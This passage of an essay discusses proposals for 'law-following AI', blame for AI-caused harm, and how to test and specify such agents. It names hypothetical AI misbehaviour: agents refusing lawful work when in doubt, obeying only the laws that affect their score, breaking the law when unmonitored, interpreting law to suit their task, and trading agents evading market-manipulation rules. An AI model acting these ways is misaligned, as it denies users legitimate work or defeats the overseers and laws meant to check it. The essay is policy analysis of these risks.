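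Refusing to punish machines carries the opposite risk. According to *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, the philosopher John Danaher expects people who can't find a proper target for blame to look for a scapegoat, such as a programmer who took every reasonable precaution. A court might help both the victim and the programmer by publicly finding that the AI caused the harm and that the programmer was not at fault.

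### Building in obedience

Abbott and Sarch remark in a footnote that programming an AI to obey the criminal law may work better than making it respond to convictions. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents this way. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that such an agent would refuse to act illegally even when the person it works for would benefit. The proposal builds on the law for human agents, who remain accountable for their own crimes. Without that rule, people could profit from harm by getting someone else to do it.

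A law-following agent differs from a deterred one, which obeys only while the expected fine exceeds the gain from breaking the law. If buying from a cheap supplier were illegal, the law-following agent would refuse at any discount, even if it knew that nobody would ever check. Making an agent follow the law also differs from incapacitating it, because the agent can still place the order.

Training would have to cover requests to break the law, including requests from the agent's own operator. It would also have to penalise refusals of lawful work, or the agent could obey the law by doing nothing. Uneven checking would be a problem here too, because the agent might learn to obey only the laws that affect its score.

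To test such an agent, a developer would need new test cases, including some where the agent would gain a lot by breaking the law and there is no fine or sign of monitoring. Rare breaches are hard to rule out, because an agent that breaks the law once in 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without a breach. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests with no breach, and those tests have to resemble the agent's real work.

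### Which laws should it follow?

Much of the law is vague. It is easy to instruct a car to stop at red lights, but harder to specify what "reasonable care" requires of an agent, because courts decide that case by case. An agent that refused whenever it was in doubt would refuse a great deal of lawful work. If it interpreted the law itself, it might choose the interpretation that suited its task. It could ask a lawyer about the hardest cases, but not about thousands of decisions a day.

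Laws also conflict. One country may require a company to keep records that another requires it to delete, so an agent working in both countries can't obey both laws. Other laws are unjust, and an agent that obeyed every law of a dictatorship might report dissidents to the police. *Law Following AI 1*, an earlier post on the idea, avoids some of these problems by asking AIs to follow a defined set of laws instead of all of them. But somebody has to choose the set, and a developer with the power to exclude unjust laws could use it to exclude inconvenient ones too.

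People want different things, and an AI's operator may want something that harms everyone else. Laws at least give the agent a public standard that its operator can't change alone. This is a reply to one objection to the post, namely that an AI doing what people want will already follow any obviously good law.

Human laws may also fit AI badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many of them depend on human concepts such as intent, so an agent trying to obey them and a court trying to convict it would both have to work out how those concepts apply to an AI. Some conduct is harmless when people do it but damaging at the speed and scale of AI. For example, large numbers of trading agents could learn to get around rules written to stop humans from manipulating markets. Agents that obeyed every existing law could still do harm until legislators changed the law.

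Criminals would have no reason to use law-following agents, and could retrain openly available models not to refuse. Governments are in a better position to require law-following agents. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before giving AI agents government power, it is essential to verify that they will obey the law even when told not to. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, and a government that replaced them with agents that obeyed every order would remove that check.
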